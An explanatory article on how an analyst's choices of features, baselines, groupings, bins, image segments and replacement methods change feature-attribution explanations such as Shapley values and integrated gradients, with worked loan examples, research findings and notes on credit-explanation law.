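# How the choice of features, baselines and concepts changes what an explanation of an AI model shows

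## What an explanation of a model is made of

An explanation of an AI model is a short account of why the model gives its outputs, in terms a person can follow. The field that produces these accounts is called explainable AI, and the part of it that studies a model's inner workings is usually called interpretability. Explanations are needed because a neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of small arithmetic steps. Its owner can print every step, but a bank manager couldn't learn from the printout why the bank's model turned down a particular customer.

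An explanation short enough to be useful has to leave out nearly all of the model's arithmetic, and the analyst chooses what to keep. For a model that scores loan applications, the analyst might describe a refusal using the columns of the application form (income, age, months in the current job), broader factors that combine several columns, or patterns of activity inside the network. Anything not covered by the chosen terms cannot appear in the explanation, however large its effect on the output. The analyst also chooses what to compare the refused customer with, perhaps the average applicant or an approved one, which data to run the analysis on, and how many reasons to report.

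An explanation, then, is an answer to a question, and the analyst wrote the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this idea a formal shape. (The title recalls a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard statistics of the day found brain areas that seemed to track the emotions in photographs of people.) The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model. To define the task, the analyst needs a set of queries $q$ that the stand-in should answer, with a distribution $\mu$ for how much weight each query gets; a class $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, such as linear formulas or small subnetworks; and a measure $D$ of how far the stand-in's answer lies from the true one. The error of a candidate explanation $e$ is then the average

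$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(C),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $C$ is the model together with the inputs under study, $q(C)$ is the true answer to the query, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation. Once the analyst has fixed $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$, it is a plain fact about the model which explanations have the lowest error. Until then there is no best explanation to find.

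### The main kinds

The most familiar kind of explanation is attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. An input feature is a variable the model receives, such as age, a word or a pixel. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups attribution techniques by how they compute the scores. Some alter or remove features and measure how the output changes, some compute the output's rate of change with respect to each feature, and some approximate the model near the input with a linear formula and use its coefficients.

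A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the output to change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. Such explanations are easy to understand and act on, but *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) points out that an analyst can always produce arbitrarily many different ones for the same decision.

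Other kinds of explanation use the network's internal workings. For every input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for internal features, which are directions or single units that they take to represent something. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but this alone does not show whether the model uses it.

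A concept vector is a direction in activation space that separates examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from other examples. The two groups together make up the concept set, and the vector depends on which examples the researcher chose for each.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labelled examples. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Google PAIR describes the training as a balance between reproducing the original activations closely and using few entries. Each entry, called a latent, has no name until a person or a labelling program adds one.

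A circuit is a part of the model's computation graph that is said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by disabling components, or overwriting their activations, and checking whether the behaviour persists. This can miss a circuit if the network has a second route to the same output, because disabling the first may change nothing.

### The Shapley value, worked once by hand

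Much of the evidence on how choices move explanations concerns one form of attribution, the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In the version for models, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The Shapley value of a feature is its contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the standard formula for feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $d$ features:

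$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus its output when none are. The bracketed term is the amount feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Since a model cannot run with missing features, the analyst has to fill them in from a baseline, an input or set of inputs that represents their absence.

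For example, a model might approve a loan only if A (income) and B (job record) are both good. It outputs 1 (approval) for an applicant with both and 0 for the baseline, an applicant with neither. The two features can be added to the baseline in only two orders, A first or B first.

| Order | Income adds | Job record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then job record | 0 | 1 |
| Job record, then income | 1 | 0 |
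| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first feature added gets no credit, because one good mark is not enough to get the loan, and the second gets the whole point. Each feature comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets 1/2.

This 1/2 is a share of credit and a poor forecast of what would happen if something changed, since removing the good income alone would remove the approval entirely. The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions at once. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. But the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation in general at about 20 features. Tree-based models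 have an exact shortcut. For other models, SHAP, the common software for Shapley values, mostly estimates them from samples.

### A changed model, a changed question, or an error

Suppose a second analyst looks at the same approved applicant and gives all the credit to the job record, scoring it 1 and income 0. At least three things could explain the difference.

The bank may have changed the model. If the new one approves anyone with a good job record and ignores income, the correct Shapley values are 0 for income and 1 for job record. The new model also approves this applicant. If nobody in the bank's files has both a poor income and a good job record, the old and new models make the same decision on every case in the files, so those decisions would not reveal the change.

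The analyst may instead have kept the original model but changed the baseline to an applicant with a good income and a bad job record. Income is now the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cannot account for any of the difference. Sarpong and Commey work through this case as the product of two numbers and get the same shift, from 1/2 each to 0 and 1. Both answers are correct because they apply to different comparisons.

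The answer can also contain an error. If the model and the original baseline stay the same, but the software samples only one order, income first, to save time, it will report 0 and 1 instead of the true values, 1/2 and 1/2. More samples would correct this error, but they would not remove a difference caused by a changed model or a changed question.

Published findings that explanations are unstable can reflect differences between models or the choices an analyst made, so it matters which one an experiment measured. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' Shapley rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5. In the paper's illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the top factor is prior convictions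 for a model built from decision trees and age for a linear one. This is better evidence that the models differ than that explanations are arbitrary. Two models can give the same outputs on every row of a dataset but different outputs on the mixtures of real and filled-in values used in a Shapley calculation. The result should worry an institution that is choosing between models, but it cannot show that an analyst's choices changed the explanation of any one model.

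An explanation can change even when the model and the input stay fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same software repeatedly on the same trained model and the same input. In their opening example, a credit model refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. One run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a rerun ranks three different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history. Alice's case is extreme for its dataset, where the usual leading feature kept first place in about 96–97% of runs with the same type of model. On a larger credit dataset, though, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs.

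Whether this disagreement between runs is error depends on the intended comparison. Each run filled in the absent features from a fresh random sample of 100 people, and Hwang and colleagues regard this background data as part of what defines the Shapley value. Strictly, then, each run computed a slightly different quantity. But nobody wants to know how Alice compares with one random sample of 100 people. If the intended comparison is with everyone in the training data, the runs give rough estimates of the same quantity, and their disagreement is error. An analyst who never stated the intended comparison cannot tell whether the runs disagree because of error or because they measured different things.

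The same study also varied the random seed for training without changing the explanation software. On the two small datasets, with under 1,000 records each, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did. On the two large datasets, with about 45,000 records each, resampling changed them more. An experiment that varied both at once could not have separated the two effects.

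More data or better software will not resolve a disagreement about which question an explanation should answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes this point about tests of whether an explanation matches the model. One common test deletes the features that the explanation names and checks that the model's score falls. Another keeps only those features and checks that the score holds up. The paper shows that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the loan case, an explanation that names income alone passes the deletion test perfectly, because the model no longer approves the loan when income is removed. It fails the other test completely, because the model does not approve a loan on income alone. The first test checks whether the decision depends on income, which is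 true, while the second checks whether income is enough for the decision, which is false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well even when the task is fixed and there is no sampling error. For example, a network with two redundant routes to one behaviour may contain two equally good candidates for the circuit behind it. In that case the question was too loose to have a single answer, and the paper advises reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

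### Who relies on explanations, and what a wrong reading costs

Developers use explanations to find faults. If a model makes a mistake because of an irrelevant feature, a wrong explanation leads them to fix the wrong thing, and the fault stays. Some developers also use explanations in safety checks before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a part on the reliability of its alignment assessment, which includes analyses of the model's internals. Misreading those analyses could make developers wrongly believe a model is safe before they release it to a very large number of users.

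An outside auditor risks clearing a model that discriminates. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes how a company could exploit disagreement between explanation methods to present an explanation in which a protected attribute such as race looks unimportant, even though it determined the prediction. An auditor could also condemn a sound model. Professionals who act on a model's advice face similar risks. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. A poor explanation can also put users off good advice.

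An explanation that gives the wrong reason can lead a person to waste effort or miss a chance to object. Alice could spend a year paying down her credit lines when her savings were the obstacle. US lenders must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and the official interpretation requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues note that it prescribes no single method for selecting them. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct it.

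European courts have said more about what an explanation must contain. After an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract over an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the scoring firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The court added that it could be appropriate to do this by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. According to Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), the German court has since held that the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. That sounds closer to attribution. The two kinds of explanation could give the same customer quite different accounts of one score.

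### The choices, in order

An auditor who sets out to explain a model, from its inputs inward, meets these choices roughly in this order:

1. Input features: which variables, or bundles of variables, the explanation may name.
2. Baseline: which input or set of inputs stands for the absence of those features.
3. Concept set: which examples define a concept that the auditor wants to find in the activations.
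4. Internal features: which directions, latents or circuits to interpret, out of the many on offer.
5. Amount shown: how much of the result reaches the reader.

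## Choosing which input features the explanation may name

An attribution method divides a total among the features on a list, so the list affects every feature's share. The list depends on people's choices, even though a given model takes only certain columns. A bank can record one fact in a single column or in five, and it can enter an age in years or as a range. An analyst can also group columns in the explanation without changing the model. Each of these choices can move credit between features, including features that nobody altered.

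### Splitting a column

In the loan example, approval requires a good income and a good job record, and each gets 1/2 of the credit. Suppose the bank starts recording the job record in two columns, one from the employer's letter and one from tax files. The two columns agree for every real applicant, so the bank can switch to a model with three inputs and make the same decisions. However, the Shapley calculation adds features one at a time, so it requires the model's output for an applicant with a good letter and a bad tax file. The credit each feature gets therefore depends on the model's output for a combination that no real applicant has had.

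If the model requires both job columns to be good, the last of the three features to join gets the whole point. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. If one good job column is enough, income gets the point unless it comes first. That happens in four of the six orders, so income gets 2/3. Each job column gets the point only in the one order where income comes first and that column second, so each gets 1/6.

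| Job record entered as | Income | Job record in total |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two columns, both required | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| Two columns, either enough | 2/3 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 |
| Two columns, treated as one group | 1/2 | 1/2 |

More columns make the effect larger. With nine job columns, income gets a score of 1/10 if the model requires all of them and 9/10 if any one is enough. The two models differ only in how they would treat applicants whose job columns don't all match, and the bank's records contain no such applicants. Yet someone who saw only the scores would think the bank had changed its policy.

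Analysts often add the scores of several columns to recover the original feature's score. In the loan example, the sums are 2/3 and 1/3 rather than the original 1/2, because income can now be added after one job column and before the other.

Leaving a feature off the list also changes how much credit the listed features get, depending on what value the software gives the missing one. Suppose the list leaves out the job record, so the explanation doesn't mention it. If the software holds the job record at the applicant's good value, losing the good income means losing the loan, so income gets the full point. If the software holds it at the baseline's bad value, income makes no difference and gets nothing.

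Overlapping columns are common because databases often store values that follow from other values. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives a loan example in which the table holds both an applicant's age and a life stage (young, middle or older) that the age fully determines. For a rejected 35-year-old, standard SHAP ranks life stage first, with a score of about 0.23. It computes this score by running the model on impossible combinations, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". When Lee and colleagues allow only combinations that fit the database, life stage scores exactly zero and age ranks first. They calculated both sets of scores in full, so the difference is not due to sampling error.

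Neither ranking is plainly wrong. The trained model may rely on the life-stage column, and a developer thinking of deleting that column would want to know. But a letter that gave "life stage" as the reason and played down age would mislead the rejected applicant about why the bank rejected them.

### Treating columns as a group

The direct remedy for split columns is to treat each group of features as a single feature. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) keeps the ordinary Shapley formula and changes only what its symbols stand for, so that $i$ is a group of features, $N$ is the set of all groups, $d$ is the number of groups, and $S$ is any collection of whole groups that leaves out $i$. In the loan example, the two job columns now form one group, so the calculation never includes an applicant with one good job column and one bad one, and income and job record again get 1/2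 each.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the single scores add up to the group value if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The loan rule breaks the first condition, because income and job record count only in combination. Real models rarely meet either condition, though the two methods can sometimes still agree. In simulations with linear models, correlation between the features made the methods disagree, but adding products of two features from different groups did not. The result for products makes sense because the Shapley value splits the joint effect of two independent features in half, whether or not they belong to larger groups. In the loan example, the methods disagree because three columns share one joint effect.

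Grouping also greatly reduces the computation needed. Sorting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of about 35 trillion.

Grouping features makes an explanation less detailed. In an example with car-insurance data, Jullum and colleagues sorted the columns into personal information, track record and car information. For one driver, a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted chance of a new claim and track record raised it. This is easy to follow, but "personal information" covered 13 columns, including gender, marital status, income and job category. A customer could not learn from the group's score whether gender had counted against them. If two columns had large but opposite effects, the group's score could be close to zero.

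The Owen value is a compromise that divides the credit between groups first and then among the members of each group. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside other measures. In the loan example, the Owen value gives income 1/2 and each job column 1/4, however the model combines the two columns.

The analyst still has to choose the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence, but they say there is no gold standard and recommend trying several groupings. Naudot and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. Even within one grouping, a high score can mean either that the group's members have a strong effect together or that several of them matter on their own.

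### Binning ages and merging races

Analysts often replace exact numbers with ranges, called bins, or merge small categories into larger ones. This can change how important a feature looks. Suppose four loan applicants are aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and SHAP fills in an absent age with a random draw from these four. The draw changes the 30-year-old's age three times in four. If the explanation records only whether someone is under 50, the draw changes her recorded value just one time in four, so her age will tend to look less important, even if the model treats 30-year-olds badly.

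Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured such effects on 2018 census data from Virginia. They trained XGBoost classifiers, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 (46,144 people, 8 features) and whether a person had public health insurance (25,524 people, 16 features). They sorted ages into bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and they merged race categories in several ways, such as into White people and everyone else.

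In the first set of experiments, they changed the data, trained a new model on it and explained that model. Binning moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had been the top feature, it frequently fell by three to five places. (Eight features can fill such a long ranking because the model received each category of a feature as a separate yes-or-no column.) Finer bins generally made age more important. Merging races mostly made race less important, though the average score could understate the change. When the data distinguished only White people from everyone else, the average score for race fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race ranked first fell drastically.

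These experiments change the model as well as the features used to explain it. A model trained with only two wide age bins cannot distinguish a 20-year-old from a 45-year-old by age, so age may matter less to it. If so, some of the change in the rankings correctly reflects a difference between the models.

The second set of experiments removes this problem. Hwang and colleagues trained the model on the original data, left it alone, and changed only the data that went to the explanation software. For one person in the income data, they replaced exact ages with the median age in each of 12 equal-width bins. Age went from first place to fifth, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.37. On the health-insurance task, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. (One passage in the paper describes these models as trained on the altered data, which contradicts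 its account of the set-up. For the single person, it states clearly that the classifier stayed fixed.)

Even with a fixed model, binning changes the input a little. The 12 bins were about six years wide, so the model received an age that could be a few years off, and a decision tree's output can change sharply over a few years. This might explain some of the fall from 0.99 to 0.37. Column-splitting may also have contributed to the race result. Hwang and colleagues scored race by adding the scores of its columns, and as in the loan example, that sum can change with the number of columns.

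I would still expect most auditors to find the merged races the more worrying case.

If a model treats Black and White applicants differently, an explanation that merges them into one category cannot show the difference. After the merge, the scores still added up to the model's original decision for about 98% of people, so checking the totals would not expose the problem. A company could exploit this to hide a model's use of age or race from an auditor. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

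### Tokens, words and sentences

Text has no columns, so the analyst has even more freedom in choosing features. Sarpong and Commey list word fragments, tokens, sentences, whole documents and system prompts among the possible units for a language model. The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer can break a blood-pressure reading such as 68/40 into several pieces, as *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, and a doctor would learn little from the score of one piece.

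A common way to score a word is to add up the scores of its tokens, as in *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025). This leaves the overall total unchanged, but the sum for a four-token word may differ from the score the word would get as a single unit, just as it may for a job record entered in four columns.

Naming larger units, such as sentences instead of tokens, can make an explanation much more useful to a reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether an explanation of one answer helps to predict a model's next answer. Three small language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of the first answer. Naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9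 percentage points. Naming the most important token changed the share by −1.1 to +0.6 points, and naming three tokens barely helped.

GPT-5-mini could see the whole passage in every condition, so the sentence only pointed it to part of the text. The result is good evidence that isolated tokens are poor explanations for this purpose. It is weaker evidence that sentence scores describe more accurately how the model works, because pointing to the relevant part of a passage could help predict any competent model.

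The best unit can also depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with words when tracing which parts of a conversation had influenced a model's later output. Sentences worked better for a method that averages attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. Punctuation and other uninformative tokens tend to receive high weights, and averaging over a longer unit reduces their effect. Words worked better for another method, AttnTrace, but required far more runs of the model. The comparison covered only 20 conversations, so the better unit for each method might differ on other data.

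Analysts can also divide the text into features by hand. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that declined to recommend a restaurant serving only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences roughly identified the relevant parts of the text. When a user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from their sentences, a measure of how well the explanation tracked the model's output rose from 0.77 to 0.96. In a small study, four experts preferred explanations with hand-divided text to two automatic kinds in 64% of comparisons. However, the user in the restaurant example divided the text to check an existing theory about the model's reasoning, so phrases that mattered for an unexpected reason could have gone without scores of their own.

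### Segments of an image

A single pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output, so explanation software usually works with larger segments. A standard choice is the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixels suit photographs better than scanned documents, where they can cut through a line of text or merge a few characters with the blank paper around them.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) show what the choice of features can hide. They trained a classifier to sort scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many of the documents carry identification codes that give away the type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues explained the classifier with LIME, which hides random sets of segments, records the model's score each time and fits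 a linear formula to the results. They ran LIME once with superpixels as the segments and once with boxes drawn around pieces of text.

With text boxes, the code ranked first in 15 of 60 documents. With superpixels, it ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An auditor who used superpixels would probably have missed the shortcut in those 10 documents. The comparison includes only documents where text boxes ranked the code first, so it doesn't measure how often superpixels would have caught a code that text boxes missed. Telnoff and colleagues also cite work in which classifiers lost substantial accuracy once researchers covered the codes, so the shortcut is well established.

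An explanation that uses only text boxes as features cannot show how a table's ruled lines or the page layout affected the model's output.

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares over 300 combinations of settings on photographs, using three image classifiers. Its quality score combines a pixel-deletion test with a test that keeps only the important pixels. Dividing images into superpixels instead of a square grid raised the score by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points for LIME, SHAP and two similar methods. When the segments stayed the same, switching among those four methods changed the score by about 1 point. Researchers who compare two methods with different default segments may therefore be comparing mostly the segments.

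Superpixels worked better than the grid on photographs, but a coarse grid gave more consistent results on documents. No segmentation seems to work best everywhere. Some researchers prefer segments that follow whole objects, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports cleaner heatmaps from these than from grids or superpixels. However, a clean heatmap is weak evidence of what the model used. If the segments follow the outline of a dog, the heatmap will too, even if the model used only the collar.

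### Fine units, groups or the units of the decision rule

Fine units are useful because they can expose a single suspicious input. An auditor who suspects that a model uses gender needs a separate score for gender rather than one score for a group of 13 personal details.

Fine units, however, need many more runs of the model. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) shows that with too few runs, no method can reliably find the segments that matter, because each run supplies a limited amount of information. Identifying which $k$ of $d$ segments matter takes $\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$ bits. For 3 important segments, that is about 15 bits if there are 60 segments and about 37 bits if there are 10,000.

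Karakaya and Ercetin demonstrate the problem on a photograph of an astronaut, using a simple artificial model that responds only to the brightness of the face, plus some random noise. With 300 runs and few segments, the explanation located the face well. As the number of segments approached 300, its accuracy fell sharply. The exact threshold won't carry over to real models, which are more complicated, but an analyst who moves from segments to pixels without using many more runs may get a detailed explanation that reflects noise.

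Grouping features avoids much of this problem, and it stops a column that has been split into several from distorting the other features' scores. It works well for features that nobody needs to tell apart, such as the yes-or-no columns that together record a person's occupation. It works badly when the grouped features raise separate legal or practical questions. A bank might reasonably group two records of the same job history, but it should keep gender and income apart even if they are correlated.

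A third option is to use the units in the model's own decision rule. The document classifier responded to a printed code, and the explanation became clear once the code was its own segment. But the analyst usually wants an explanation because the rule is unknown, and the rule may not have tidy units. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, gives the example of a heart-risk model built from many decision trees, where one measurement from an exercise test might appear in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds. A single score for that measurement summarises the thresholds without showing any of them.

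Krishnamoorthy proposes building models in which each original variable appears in at most one tree and every prediction is a sum of named rules that do not overlap. On 12 clinical datasets, this cut the number of conditions a reviewer would have to read by a factor of 9 to 87 compared with XGBoost, with competitive accuracy. This helps a hospital that is still choosing a model, but an auditor of a finished model has to guess which parts of the input the model uses and then test the guess, for instance by covering the code on an invoice and checking whether the classifier still recognises the invoice.

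## Choosing the baseline for feature attribution

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on the code on an invoice by covering or replacing the code, but the change in output reflects the replacement as well as the missing code. A white patch looks like blank paper, a black patch looks like a redaction, and a code copied from another document might lead the classifier to predict that document's type.

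Every attribution method that compares a model's output with and without a feature needs a baseline to supply a value for the missing feature. Zero is a popular choice. It makes some sense for photographs, where it usually means a black pixel, but it can be meaningless in a table. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where zero is just one of the categories. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral value, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the scores.

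### From a baseline to a score

In the Shapley value, the baseline enters through $v(S)$, the amount that a group of features $S$ adds to the output. With a single baseline $b$,

$$v_b(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}) - f(b)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input under study, and $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ is a hybrid that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $b$. Most users of SHAP supply many baselines at once, called a background dataset. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the result is simply the average of the values for each baseline on its own:

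$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \phi_i^{(k)}$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is feature $i$'s Shapley value under baseline number $k$. An analyst who uses a background dataset has therefore still chosen baselines, only more of them.

Integrated gradients is the other widely used method with an explicit baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it for neural networks. Where the Shapley calculation switches features from baseline to input one at a time, integrated gradients moves all of them together along a straight line:

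$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is how far feature $i$ moves. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a number of points, typically 20 to 300.

Using the slope at the input itself is simpler and needs no baseline, but Sundararajan and colleagues reject this method because it can miss a feature that affects the output. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its one input goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the feature would get no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients credits the feature with the full increase of 1.

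Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both produce scores that add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. They can divide this total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the full total of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

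The original argument for integrated gradients was that only this method meets a list of conditions that an attribution should meet. Other researchers found counterexamples to that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since provided four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a class of methods. These conditions don't help anyone choose a baseline, because they take the baseline as given.

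### One product, three baselines

A small example shows how much feature attributions depend on the baseline. A model multiplies two numbers, $f = x_1 \times x_2$, so for the input (3, 2) the output is 6.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With the baseline (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the product at zero, and then changing the other raises it to 6, so each gets half the credit. With the baseline (3, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value and only $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. With (0, 2), $x_1$ gets it all. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree in all three cases.

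A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. This matters a good deal for audits.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. All three baselines pass this check. They also recommend a baseline that contains no signal, which isn't necessarily (0, 0) because what counts as "no signal" depends on what the numbers mean. If $x_1$ is a price and $x_2$ is the number of units sold, then (3, 0) is a product priced at 3 that nobody has bought yet. For a shop, that is a more natural starting point than (0, 0), a free product that nobody takes.

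With a background dataset, the credits still depend on the mix of baselines it contains. If it contains (3, 0) and (0, 2) equally often, the credits are 3 and 3. If it contains (0, 2) three times as often as (3, 0), they are 4.5 and 1.5. By adjusting the mix, an analyst can get any split from 6 and 0 to 0 and 6.

Averaging the baselines before computing the attributions saves time but changes the result. The average of (3, 0) and (0, 2) is (1.5, 1), where the output is 1.5. That leaves 4.5 to divide between the two inputs, so each gets 2.25 instead of 3. SHAP users often take a similar shortcut when they replace a large background dataset with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues point out that the clustered version estimates a different set of Shapley values, so more computing will not make it converge on the values for the full data.

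### Marginal and conditional replacement

With a background dataset there is a further choice, which is whether the replacement values should fit the features that are still present. Marginal replacement draws them from the whole dataset, whatever the other features are. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the features still present. Up to a constant, the two definitions are

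$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $X$ is a random case from the dataset.

The difference is easiest to see when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose a model's score equals the applicant's income in thousands, $x_1$, and the model ignores a second income column, $x_2$, that always matches the first. The average applicant earns 30 and the applicant whose score we want to explain earns 50, so there are 20 points to explain.

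| Features present | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| $x_1$ only | 50 | 50 |
| $x_2$ only | 30 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 20 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

Under marginal replacement, knowing $x_2$ doesn't help predict the score, because the software still fills in $x_1$ at random. Under conditional replacement, the only people who match an $x_2$ of 50 also have an $x_1$ of 50, so knowing $x_2$ is enough to determine the score, and the copy gets half the credit.

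The case for marginal replacement is that the model never uses $x_2$. Changing the values in that column would not change any applicant's score, so it is strange for an explanation of the model to give $x_2$ an attribution of 10. Marginal replacement is also easy to do, since it doesn't require estimating how the features depend on each other.

The case for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement runs the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as an $x_1$ of 30 with an $x_2$ of 50. This is harmless if the model ignores one of the columns. But a neural network that uses both was never trained on an example in which they differ, so its output on such inputs could be almost anything.

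Conditional replacement also suits some questions better, such as whether a model's scores differ by gender. Suppose a hiring model ignores the gender column but relies on another column that nearly always matches gender. Marginal replacement gives gender zero credit, which is correct about the formula but misses that the model can still disadvantage women through the other column. Conditional replacement gives gender some credit because gender predicts the score.

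Lee and colleagues describe the dispute as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. They also object that, in practice, the conditional version requires the analyst to estimate how the features depend on each other, and any error in that estimate directly affects the scores. In controlled tests where they knew which feature was dominant, their own database-based method identified it, and neither ordinary SHAP nor conditional SHAP did.

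A retrained model might use $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ and still give every real applicant the same score as before. Marginal credits would then flip from 20 and 0 to 0 and 20, while conditional credits would stay at 10 and 10. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated and several models fit equally well, no method can rank every feature in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across them.

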